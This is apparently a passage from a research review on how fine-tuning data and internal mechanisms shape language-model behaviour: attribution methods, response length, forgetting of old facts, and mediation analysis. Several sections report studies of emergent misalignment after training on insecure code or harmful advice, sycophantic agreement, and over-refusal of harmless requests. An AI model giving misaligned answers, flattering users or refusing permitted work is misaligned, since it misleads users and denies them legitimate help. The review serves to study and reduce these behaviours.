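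Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) had more success with attribution in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They asked whether harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment, and found that filtering by attribution score could substantially strengthen or weaken the misalignment. The scores worked best for the model that had produced them. Simply rating each example's harmfulness could also identify the influential ones. EK-FAC's weak result in the table therefore doesn't show that attribution fails in general.

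The control shows that three of the four methods can work when half the data are bad and all the bad examples share a topic, but finding 50 examples among 25,000 is harder. The judge was also given nearly the same instructions for every behaviour, which were to ignore the topic of each example and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. Those signs are relevant to the both-sides habit but have little to do with bold text, so the judge's failure on formatting is weak evidence that no small set of examples was responsible.

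### Did fine-tuning teach the habits or bring them out?

Rosser and Lee suggest that the mid-trained model could already act as an assistant, complete with most of these habits, and that SFT mainly made it do so more consistently. In their terms, SFT elicited the habits instead of teaching them. A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let $p$ be the share of responses in which the model acts as an assistant, $q$ the rate of the habit in those responses, and $q_0$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

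$$B = p\,q + (1-p)\,q_0.$$

Teaching a habit raises $q$, its rate among assistant-like answers, whereas eliciting it raises $p$, the share of answers that are assistant-like. In the experiment, the share of usable, assistant-like answers rose from 14.5% in the mid-trained model to 49% after SFT. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of such answers and never in others. Its overall rate would then rise from 8.7% to 29.4% with $q$ unchanged. Deleting examples that show the habit would do little to prevent this rise, because the remaining examples in the assistant's format, such as coding problems, would still raise $p$.

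If this is right, most of the difference between the two models should disappear when only usable answers are counted. It did for some habits, but a clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings. The pattern was similar when the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which helped it stay on task but did not increase refusal at all. In another test, they cut off the published SFT model's responses just before a habit appeared and had both models continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits too, but SFT seemed to have taught validation and refusal.

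Mid-training is a plausible source of the earlier habits. It used 100 billion tokens of maths, code, instructions and reasoning traces, including Tülu 3, which also supplied part of the later SFT data. Filtering only the SFT set would not remove what the model had already learned from Tülu 3.

The main alternative to elicitation is diffuse teaching, in which nearly every SFT example raises $q$ a little. Diffuse teaching also predicts that targeted filtering will do no better than random removal, so the central result cannot distinguish it from elicitation. The coding-only result cannot either, because answers to coding problems might carry traces of a general style. The comparison of usable answers is better evidence, and it favours elicitation for the habits where the gap closed.

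Validation doesn't fit the elicitation account as well. SFT seems to have taught it, although there were few explicit examples and removing a tenth of the data made no difference. The teaching could have been spread across many examples, or Rosser and Lee could have failed to find the responsible ones. When they repeated the experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, with four times as much training, filtering reduced validation somewhat more, especially when they removed 10% of the data. This suggests that mid-training had supplied part of the habit. But models with low scores for a habit often had low scores for acting as an assistant too, so some of the reduction may reflect worse training overall.

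*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users by filtering its preference data. The filtering method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after 30,000 examples were deleted, but it had no effect on agreement even after 60,000 deletions. The paper concludes that the tendency to agree is spread across the data. This is reasonable but not certain, since the method may have missed the relevant examples.

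The small scale of the OLMo experiment probably favours elicitation, because an adapter trained on 1% of the data is more likely to bring out existing habits than to build new ones. The adapter also gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published SFT model. The full training run could have taught more, and filtering might then have had more to remove.

### Training sets that change response length

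The clearest evidence about length comes from comparing whole training sets. Mistral's developers did this when they added long reasoning traces to the SFT data for *Ministral 3*, and they linked the traces to longer outputs. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also found this link in models fine-tuned on such traces, including one family trained on traces for just 1,000 questions. On a set of maths problems, these models wrote more than their base models and more than models trained with reinforcement learning.

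Their wrong answers were also longer on average than their correct ones. In one wrong answer, the model repeated the same paragraph until it reached the length limit. So some apparent verbosity is a failure to stop rather than a wordy style, and it may have a different cause in the data.

The training objective matters as well as the examples. According to *Ministral 3*, plain SFT on reasoning data left the 3-billion-parameter model too verbose, with many repetitions and some responses that never ended. The developers reduced the problem by training the model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than to predict only the token in the training text. Ranking the training examples under a fixed loss would not have revealed this remedy.

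A model doesn't simply copy the length of its training responses. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 longest responses in the Alpaca dataset. After an early stage of training, the models' replies became steadily shorter, while judges preferred them more often.

Training on examples with explicit length limits can even make a model worse at controlling length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 8,732 prompts that asked for between 10 and 4,000 words. On a benchmark of short responses, the average error in length rose for every model, and for Qwen2.5-7B it doubled from 24 to 48. The researchers suspect that long responses dominated the loss because they contain many more tokens. If they are right, the balance of lengths in a batch affects verbosity even when every example follows its instructions.

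Training data can also make responses shorter. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports this for pretraining rather than SFT, in models that answer questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model, trained on concise and correct data, averaged about 30 tokens per response. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and was about one percentage point more accurate. The two models differ in many ways besides their data.

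The fairer comparison is with a model of the same size that DatologyAI trained in the same way on the uncurated data. The company estimates computing cost per correct answer as

$$\text{cost} = \frac{2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{average response length}}{\text{accuracy}}.$$

This measure was 2.3 times as high for the uncurated model, partly because its accuracy was 14.2 percentage points lower. Applying the formula to the reported figures implies that its responses were about 1.9 times as long. Curation therefore shortened responses substantially, though by far less than the comparison with Qwen suggests. It also changed the quality of the data, so comparing the curated and uncurated models does not isolate the effect of short examples.

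### Where the network represents length

Before a model writes the first word of a response, its activations contain information about how long the response will be. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on three instruction-tuned models, including OLMo-3 7B. A probe using the activations at the end of a grade-school maths problem predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's response with an average error of 42 tokens. Always guessing the median length gave an error of 59, and predicting from the prompt's length and wording gave 51. About half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median could therefore come from surface features of the prompt.

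A second probe estimated the number of tokens remaining at each point in the response. It was usually more accurate than counting down from the initial estimate, so the activations contain new information about length as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait". The activations might indicate that more work remains, but the probe may also have learned to add tokens whenever that word appears.

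Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama along the probe's direction at layer 24. This changed the average response length from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The result shows that the direction can control length, but not that the model normally uses it, so they avoid describing the estimate as a plan. They did not ablate the direction, steer along random directions, or measure whether the shorter solutions were still correct.

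Models seem to represent the length still to come at deeper layers than the length already written. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang, Du and colleagues could predict a response's final length from its first-token activations, but only at about layer 10 and above. At the last token, probes could detect the length of the finished response as early as layer 2. Training models to count the words in their own responses barely changed how well they met a length limit, although it did help when reinforcement learning followed.

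Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models summarise sentences and used each component's output to predict how many tokens the model had written so far. The attention output of the second layer was usually the best predictor, explaining over 90% of the variation in most models. That alone is unsurprising, since a transformer receives information about position. Altering individual units in Llama-2-13B-Chat provided stronger evidence. Multiplying the most predictive units by a negative number made summaries longer, while changing the least predictive units had almost no effect. In one example, a summary grew from 7 words to 19 by repeating more of the original sentence.

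Moon and colleagues also compared these units before and after fine-tuning. Before, the three most predictive units varied with the prompt, and multiplying the top units by a positive number shortened summaries only when the prompt gave detailed information about length. After fine-tuning on summaries, the three units that had been most predictive with detailed prompts were the most predictive with every kind of prompt, and scaling the top units worked for all of them. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use an existing mechanism more widely, which is closer to eliciting an ability than to teaching a new one.

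The pattern was different in newer models with grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their computations. In these models, scaling the units controlled length only after fine-tuning, so training may have given the units a role they did not have before. The fine-tuning task was to shorten sentences, and Moon and colleagues did not test whether the same units make a chatbot pad its answers.

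## Why does learning new facts damage the recall of old ones?

Researchers can test which facts are new to a model before training starts, so they can identify in advance the examples that might damage its recall of old facts. Habits of style are harder to trace to particular examples because they may come from nearly the whole training set. Papers on this subject usually call the new errors hallucinations, meaning wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before training.

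### Known and unknown facts

By 2023 several researchers had conjectured that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They sorted facts into four classes by the method that Kaplan and colleagues later adopted, using ten sets of worked examples. After each set, they recorded the base model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

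| Class | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example, removing them helped a great deal. The harm therefore came from learning the unknown facts, not from their presence in the data.

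A simple regression summarised the pattern. If $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the dataset, then test accuracy in per cent was roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

With equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the regression gives 40.1% once the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Because $u$ grows with training time, the regression alone cannot separate the effect of unknown facts from that of longer training. In the deletion experiment, long training did little harm without the unknown facts, which separates the two effects. The damage also extended to types of questions absent from the training data, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there (−3.0).

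Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted. But the model answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, so at the best stopping point it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

### Which parameters take up the new facts?

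Kaplan and colleagues followed this design in their experiments with Qwen 2.5 and also froze parts of the network. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at the end of training.

| Parameters trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
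| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The attention-only model learned almost no new facts, so it had little that could interfere with the old ones. Its results therefore don't establish that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. Training only parts of those layers supports this explanation. Training only their input matrices taught the model 24% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88.3%, while training only their output matrices taught it 9% and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, whichever part is frozen.

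The results for larger models are another reason not to blame the feed-forward layers alone. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, restricting training to the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and only restricting it to a single attention matrix did. Larger attention blocks may be able to store enough new facts to damage the recall of old ones.

Accuracy fell more on less firmly known facts, dropping from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" ones. Training only on highly known facts also caused losses. It reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%, lower than after training on the full mixture, which included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that such training favours a way of retrieving facts that works only for firmly stored ones.

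### Habit, capacity or interference?

There are at least three possible causes. SFT rewards an answer to every question, so the model may learn to answer regardless of what it knows. In that case, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts are about. The network may instead run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones, and the damage should then depend on how many new facts there are. Or new facts may interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way, in which case the damage should depend mainly on how similar the representations are.

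Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names recombined from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the place name, not the answer.

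They then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each recombined name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's final-layer activations for each kind resembled those for real cities. The closer the resemblance, the more accuracy fell after fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts.

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
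|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the model simply runs out of storage, since a million random identifiers should take up at least as much space as a million realistic names. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess whenever a name looks like those in its training data. That habit would carry over from Bergadena to Milan but not from Loc_fcfb46ee to Milan, and the intermediate names would produce the same gradual increase.

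The model's activations provide some further evidence for interference. In a middle layer, the representations of real places shifted by about 5% in cosine distance while the model learned the question format. The shift then stayed at about 5% when the new names were identifiers, but grew to about 11% when they were recombined names.

### Forgetting in an associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity matters by treating the network's store of facts as one matrix. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$, called its key. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a direction $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, the memory and the score it gives to an answer are

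$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Now take one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a new subject $x_j$ with the answer $a_j$. If $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them, the step adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top.$$

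Multiplying by the key of an old subject $x_h$ gives the change in its scores:

$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\big]\,\big[k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h}\big].$$

The first bracket depends on the answers. The second is the overlap between the new and old keys, which determines how much of the change reaches the old fact.

Suppose there are only two answers, Italy and Greece, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece and gives each country a probability of 50%. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an overlap of 0.7 between Bergadena and Milan, one step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.035 and lowers its score for Italy by the same amount, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.07. With an overlap of 0.05, the lead would shrink by 0.005.

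In a real dataset, different new facts push Milan towards different countries, and the pushes partly cancel. Their combined size then grows like the distance covered in a random walk, with the square root of

$$S_h = \sum_j (k_{x_j}\cdot k_{x_h})^2.$$

The risk of forgetting a fact rises with $\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}\,/\,m_h$, where $m_h$ is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning and $d$ is the number of dimensions. This fits the greater losses among "maybe known" facts, which presumably have smaller leads.

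The formula predicts damage less accurately when the number of facts and their similarity both vary. If the cosines in the table above are the overlaps, a million identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand recombined names cannot give more than 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. By the formula, the identifiers should do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10. One possible reason is that raw cosines include features common to all inputs, which do not help the model tell one place from another. The formula also rests on an upper bound, so it may overstate the damage from some keys.

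The account also simplifies by treating the keys as fixed during training, although the activation measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. It explains why similar names do more damage to recall, but it can't yet predict how many old facts a model will forget when trained on a given dataset.

### A remedy, and a test on ordinary data

On this account, the damage consists of changed answer scores, so limiting changes in the model's output should protect old facts better than limiting changes in its weights. Kaplan and colleagues tested a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy, then trained it on known and new facts with a penalty for moving its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts and kept 90.8% accuracy on the held-out ones. Held-out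 accuracy was 80.9% when they penalised changes in the weights instead, and 83.4% in the best LoRA run.

In the experiment with invented places, the penalty worked just as well when it covered only the 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it gave no protection when it covered 76 random tokens. This agrees with the account, since the plausible rival answers are among the most probable tokens.

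The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, in which facts appear only incidentally, to test whether forgetting occurs with more typical SFT data. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Held-out facts at the end | Change from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
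| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

These results point in the same direction as the controlled experiments, but the test sets and the differences are small. The test had 229 questions, so standard SFT ended about 17 correct answers below the highest score and only about 6 below its own starting point. AlpacaEval used 200 instructions, and the untrained model's score varied by 2 points between evaluations, so self-distillation's advantage over standard SFT on that benchmark could be due to chance.

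### Attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a different internal explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first used continued pretraining to teach the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 the biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then used facts about half of these 2,000 as the known facts for SFT and kept the other half for testing only. The unknown facts were about the remaining 1,000 people.

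When all the SFT questions about one attribute, such as university, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for the test people was less than half that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell little. The mix of known and unknown facts about an attribute mattered more than the number of unknown ones. Accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated if the data kept some known facts about the same attribute, but even a small number of unknown facts reduced it severely if there were no known ones.

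Dang and colleagues then measured the model's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24. Attention to the name was lower where accuracy was lower. They argue that learning unknown facts draws attention away from the name and towards the rest of the question, so the model relies on wording instead of looking up the person.

One remedy, KnownPatch, trains the model first on unknown facts alone, then on known facts that make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and attention to names also recovered. Mixing the same known facts in at random helped less. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the added known facts did not cover.

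Something else could affect both attention and accuracy, so the researchers also penalised changes in the outputs of the attention layers during training. This reduced errors on the affected attribute and on a separate set of real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty, so it is doubtful that reduced attention to names is the main cause of those errors. The penalty may have helped because it also restricts the information that attention layers pass on.

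### Do the two accounts conflict?

Old facts may become harder to tell apart in storage, or the model may fail to look them up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tried to separate these possibilities in a transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns, including attention to names, hardly changed. A small feed-forward network with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting when it learned new key-answer pairs.

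This supports the storage account, at least for a small model whose fine-tuning text has the same form as its pretraining text. It appears to contradict Dang and colleagues, but the two groups made different comparisons. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model over time, while Dang and colleagues compared a model trained on unknown facts with one trained on known facts. Dang and colleagues report that training on known facts raises attention to names, so attention could stay stable in a model trained on unknown facts and still be lower than in the model trained on known ones.

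The tasks differ as well. In the harshest experiments by Dang and colleagues, all the training examples of an attribute were unknown to the model, so it never practised answering questions about that attribute from memory. Much of the low accuracy may come from failing to learn this skill rather than from losing knowledge. KnownPatch supports this reading. The patch contained no facts about the test people, so it couldn't have retaught their biographies, which must therefore still have been in the network.

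In theory, a model could learn this skill without changing its stored facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer whose facts are stored in a frozen feed-forward layer. The paper proves that adjusting attention alone is enough for the model to infer the relevant relation from two examples in a prompt and then retrieve the right fact. In the experiments, eight training sequences were often enough. The model is far simpler than Qwen, and its training data explicitly named the relation, but the result is consistent with how quickly KnownPatch restored recall.

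In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, half the training data were known facts of the same kinds. The model practised retrieval throughout and still lost about 15 points, so poor retrieval is a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because the order of the data mattered in the KnownPatch experiments, and training on known facts at the end might have repaired some of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may disrupt retrieval of a fact without erasing it.

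Both studies also found that errors spread through similar text. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested them on variants of those questions. Performance fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, but by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. Names like Bergadena resemble real names in spelling as well as in the model's activations, so some of the apparent overlap in meaning may be overlap in tokens.

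### What influence functions could add

Research on attribution and facts began by looking for the examples that taught a model a fact, not the causes of forgetting. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT5, and tested whether attribution could find the sentences that stated each newly learned fact. They compared TracIn, similarity between activations, and BM25, a keyword search that does not use the model. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, which average 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so 1 is perfect.

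| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Activation similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Keyword search performed best on real facts, partly because the questions shared words with the sentences that stated the facts. Akyürek and colleagues also point to saturation. If a model almost knows a fact before fine-tuning, the sentences that state it produce only small gradients, so TracIn has little to detect. The test did not include influence functions with an inverse Hessian, which required too much computation at the time.

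Later work found weaknesses in both approaches. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25 did much worse after paraphrasing, and that TracIn missed supporting examples whose questions took a different form. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studied the same problem for pretraining data. With Pythia-1B, the best gradient method beat keyword search after Jiao and colleagues removed the matching words from their benchmark.

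To explain forgetting, we need the opposite search, for new examples that lower the score of an old fact. The associative-memory formula already gives the effect of each new example on that score. The gradient of $s_y(x_h)$ with respect to $W$ is $u_y k_{x_h}^\top$, and the gradient of the loss on the new fact is $-(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)k_{x_j}^\top$. Multiplying their dot product by $-\eta$ gives exactly the formula for $\Delta s_y(x_h)$. For this one matrix, TracIn's single-step score and the internal-mechanism explanation therefore use the same calculation.

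An influence function would add a correction for curvature. With EK-FAC's approximation, the overlap between keys becomes roughly

$$k_{x_j}^\top A^{-1} k_{x_h},$$

where $A$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the training data. The inverse gives less weight to features that most keys share. It might therefore explain why random identifiers do so little harm despite a cosine of 0.45 with real cities, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

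Influence scores could also give a more detailed answer than the regression by Gekhman and colleagues, which treats every unknown fact as equally harmful. A researcher could take the held-out facts that a model lost and estimate how each unknown training example changed the probability of the right answer relative to the new wrong one. If the examples with the most negative scores caused the forgetting, retraining without them should preserve more old facts than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen unknown examples. A second control would remove the unknown examples whose names most resemble those in the forgotten facts, since similarity alone might identify the harmful examples just as well.

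Once the model has fully learned a new fact, the gradient of the loss on that fact is close to zero, so a score from the final checkpoint could make a harmful example look harmless. Scores should be more informative if they come from checkpoints after the model has learned the question format but before it has learned most of the new facts. They would also need to cover the attention weights, which the EK-FAC scores of Grosse and colleagues and Luo and colleagues leave out, because some forgetting may occur when the model stops attending to the name.

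## When do the two kinds of explanation contradict each other?

The two kinds of explanation contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same experiment. Influence scores and internal interventions often seem to conflict for the same fine-tuned model. For instance, deleting the top-ranked training examples may leave a behaviour intact, while ablating one direction ends it. Both results can be true because deletion and ablation are different experiments.

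### Apparent and real conflicts

Some apparent conflicts come from different baselines. Deleting examples changes only what the model learned in fine-tuning, but ablating a component also removes what that component learned in pretraining. If the base model already refused some harmless requests, ablation could remove more refusals than any deletion from the SFT data. Apparent conflicts can also come from the choice of checkpoint, because a fully learned example can have an attribution score near zero at the end of training even if it greatly changed a component earlier.

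Different proxies can also produce an apparent conflict. As a proxy for misalignment, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones on questions unrelated to the training data. The first training step on insecure code raised this preference more than the first step on the same code presented as educational material. In the answers the models wrote after training, the order was, if anything, reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

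Interventions on the same direction can have opposite effects during and after training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a direction linked to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating it in a model already trained on openly harmful data cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Steering away from it while the model trained on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28%. Steering along random directions caused no such rise. One possible reason is that training compensated for the steering, which left the model further along the direction once the steering stopped.

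Nadaf, by contrast, prevented misalignment by projecting a small set of persona directions out of the activations during training. This reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients instead had no effect. "Suppressing the direction" can therefore refer to several experiments with different results.

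The two kinds of explanation contradicted each other in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. The EK-FAC ranking and the activation-based ranking each implied that removing its own top examples would reduce misalignment most. After retraining, removing the activation-based ranking's top examples left about half as much misalignment as removing EK-FAC's, though each method was run only once. Luo and colleagues also compared influence scores with projection onto a direction, and influence scores did better for rewriting responses as abstentions.

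### Many examples, one direction

Suppose that each of 100 training examples adds 0.1 to a model's activation along one direction, and that the model refuses a harmless question if the total is at least 2. After fine-tuning, the total is 10. Deleting any one example, or even any ten, leaves the total at 9 or more, so the model still refuses. Ablating the direction reduces the total to 0, and the model stops refusing.

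A researcher would have to delete 81 examples to end the refusal, but could end it by rewriting only 41 if each new response changed its example's contribution from 0.1 to −0.1. The total would then be 5.9 − 4.1 = 1.8. This may be one reason rewriting worked for Luo and colleagues when deletion did not. Redundancy of this kind could also explain why filtering fails on style.

Whether influence scores reveal the redundancy depends on the proxy. If the proxy is the total itself, the scores add up correctly. Now suppose that the proxy is the probability of refusing, and that it rises smoothly with the total $s$:

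$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-2)}}.$$

At $s = 10$, the curve is almost flat, so the summed scores predict that deleting 90 examples will lower $p$ by only 0.003. The actual fall is 0.73. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for interactions between examples. In this toy case, where deletion changes the total by $\delta = -9$, their estimate is

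$$\Delta p \approx p'(s)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p''(s)\,\delta^2.$$

The correction increases the predicted fall to just 0.017, because it also uses only the shape of the curve near $s = 10$. It did improve predictions of the effect of deleting groups in all six of the smaller models and datasets that Heo and colleagues tested. Using the log-odds of refusing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s-2$, as the proxy would solve the problem, but using the log-probability would not.

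Summed scores can still be useful for real groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested groups of up to 25% of the training data and found that the estimates consistently tracked the actual effects, even for large groups of similar examples. But *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the examples with the highest individual scores do not always form the most influential group, because some examples have much more effect together than separately and others cancel each other out.

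### One example, two heads

Suppose that a single example trains two attention heads, each of which adds 3 along the direction. The total is 6, and the threshold is still 2. Deleting the example reduces the total to 0 and ends the refusal. Ablating one head leaves 3, so the model still refuses. Removing examples one at a time would therefore reveal the cause, but ablating heads one at a time would not.

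In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares such cases to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Neither throw was necessary, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. Mueller recommends testing components both by removing them where they are active and by adding them where they are not. In the toy case, copying either head's output into the model trained without the example gives a total of 3, enough to make it refuse.

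Mueller also notes that no one had yet demonstrated exact redundancy of this kind in large language models. The effects of components usually add together, so ablating one has at least a small effect. A graded measure would detect that effect here, since the total falls from 6 to 3 even though the model still refuses.

Adding up scores for single components can also mislead. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives an example in which one component passes a change to a second, which passes it to the output. Each component seems to carry the whole change, so the sum counts it twice. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found the opposite for models' representations of instructions. Patching several parts together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, both before and after post-training.

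### Crossing the data with the component

A crossed experiment tests both explanations at once. The researcher trains one model with a set of examples and another without it. The researcher then runs both models on the same prompt, setting a chosen component in each model to the value it has in the other. The table shows invented over-refusal rates.

| Training data | Component value from the model trained without the set | Component value from the model trained with the set |
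|---|---|---|
| Without the set | 10% | not yet measured |
| With the set | 16% | 40% |

The set raises over-refusal by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%. Resetting the component removes 24 of those points and leaves the other 6. This would support the claim that these examples raise over-refusal mostly by changing this component, a claim that neither explanation could establish alone.

The empty cell matters because the 24 points may depend on other changes too. Let $B_{dc}$ be the over-refusal rate, where $d = 1$ if the training data included the set and $c = 1$ if the component's value comes from the model trained with it. The total effect then has three parts:

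$$B_{11}-B_{00} = \underbrace{(B_{10}-B_{00})}_{\text{without the component}} + \underbrace{(B_{01}-B_{00})}_{\text{component alone}} + \underbrace{(B_{11}-B_{10}-B_{01}+B_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

This is a form of mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a more general version with a fourth part. That part is zero here because the mediator's reference value is its value without the treatment.

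If the empty cell is 34%, the component alone adds 24 points and the interaction is zero. The component's share is then 80%, whether the researcher resets it in one model or copies it into the other. If the cell is 18%, copying the component adds only 8 points, while resetting it still removes 24. The interaction accounts for the 16-point difference, so no single percentage describes the component's share.

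In an extreme case, the interaction accounts for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives the example of a drug that activates a protein, where neither has any effect without the other. Redundancy makes the interaction negative, as in the two-head case, where copying in one head produces the full behaviour but resetting one head removes none of it.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it, as Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*. If the empty cell is 28%, the interaction is 6 percentage points but almost zero on the log-odds scale. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that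 an interaction can be informative in itself. Here, it could mean that the examples also changed something else that the component needs in order to cause refusals.

### What the analysis assumes

Mediation analysis in patients requires strong assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Three rule out hidden common causes of treatment and outcome, of mediator and outcome, and of treatment and mediator. The fourth concerns combinations that nobody can observe, such as a patient who takes a drug but has the protein level they would have had without it.

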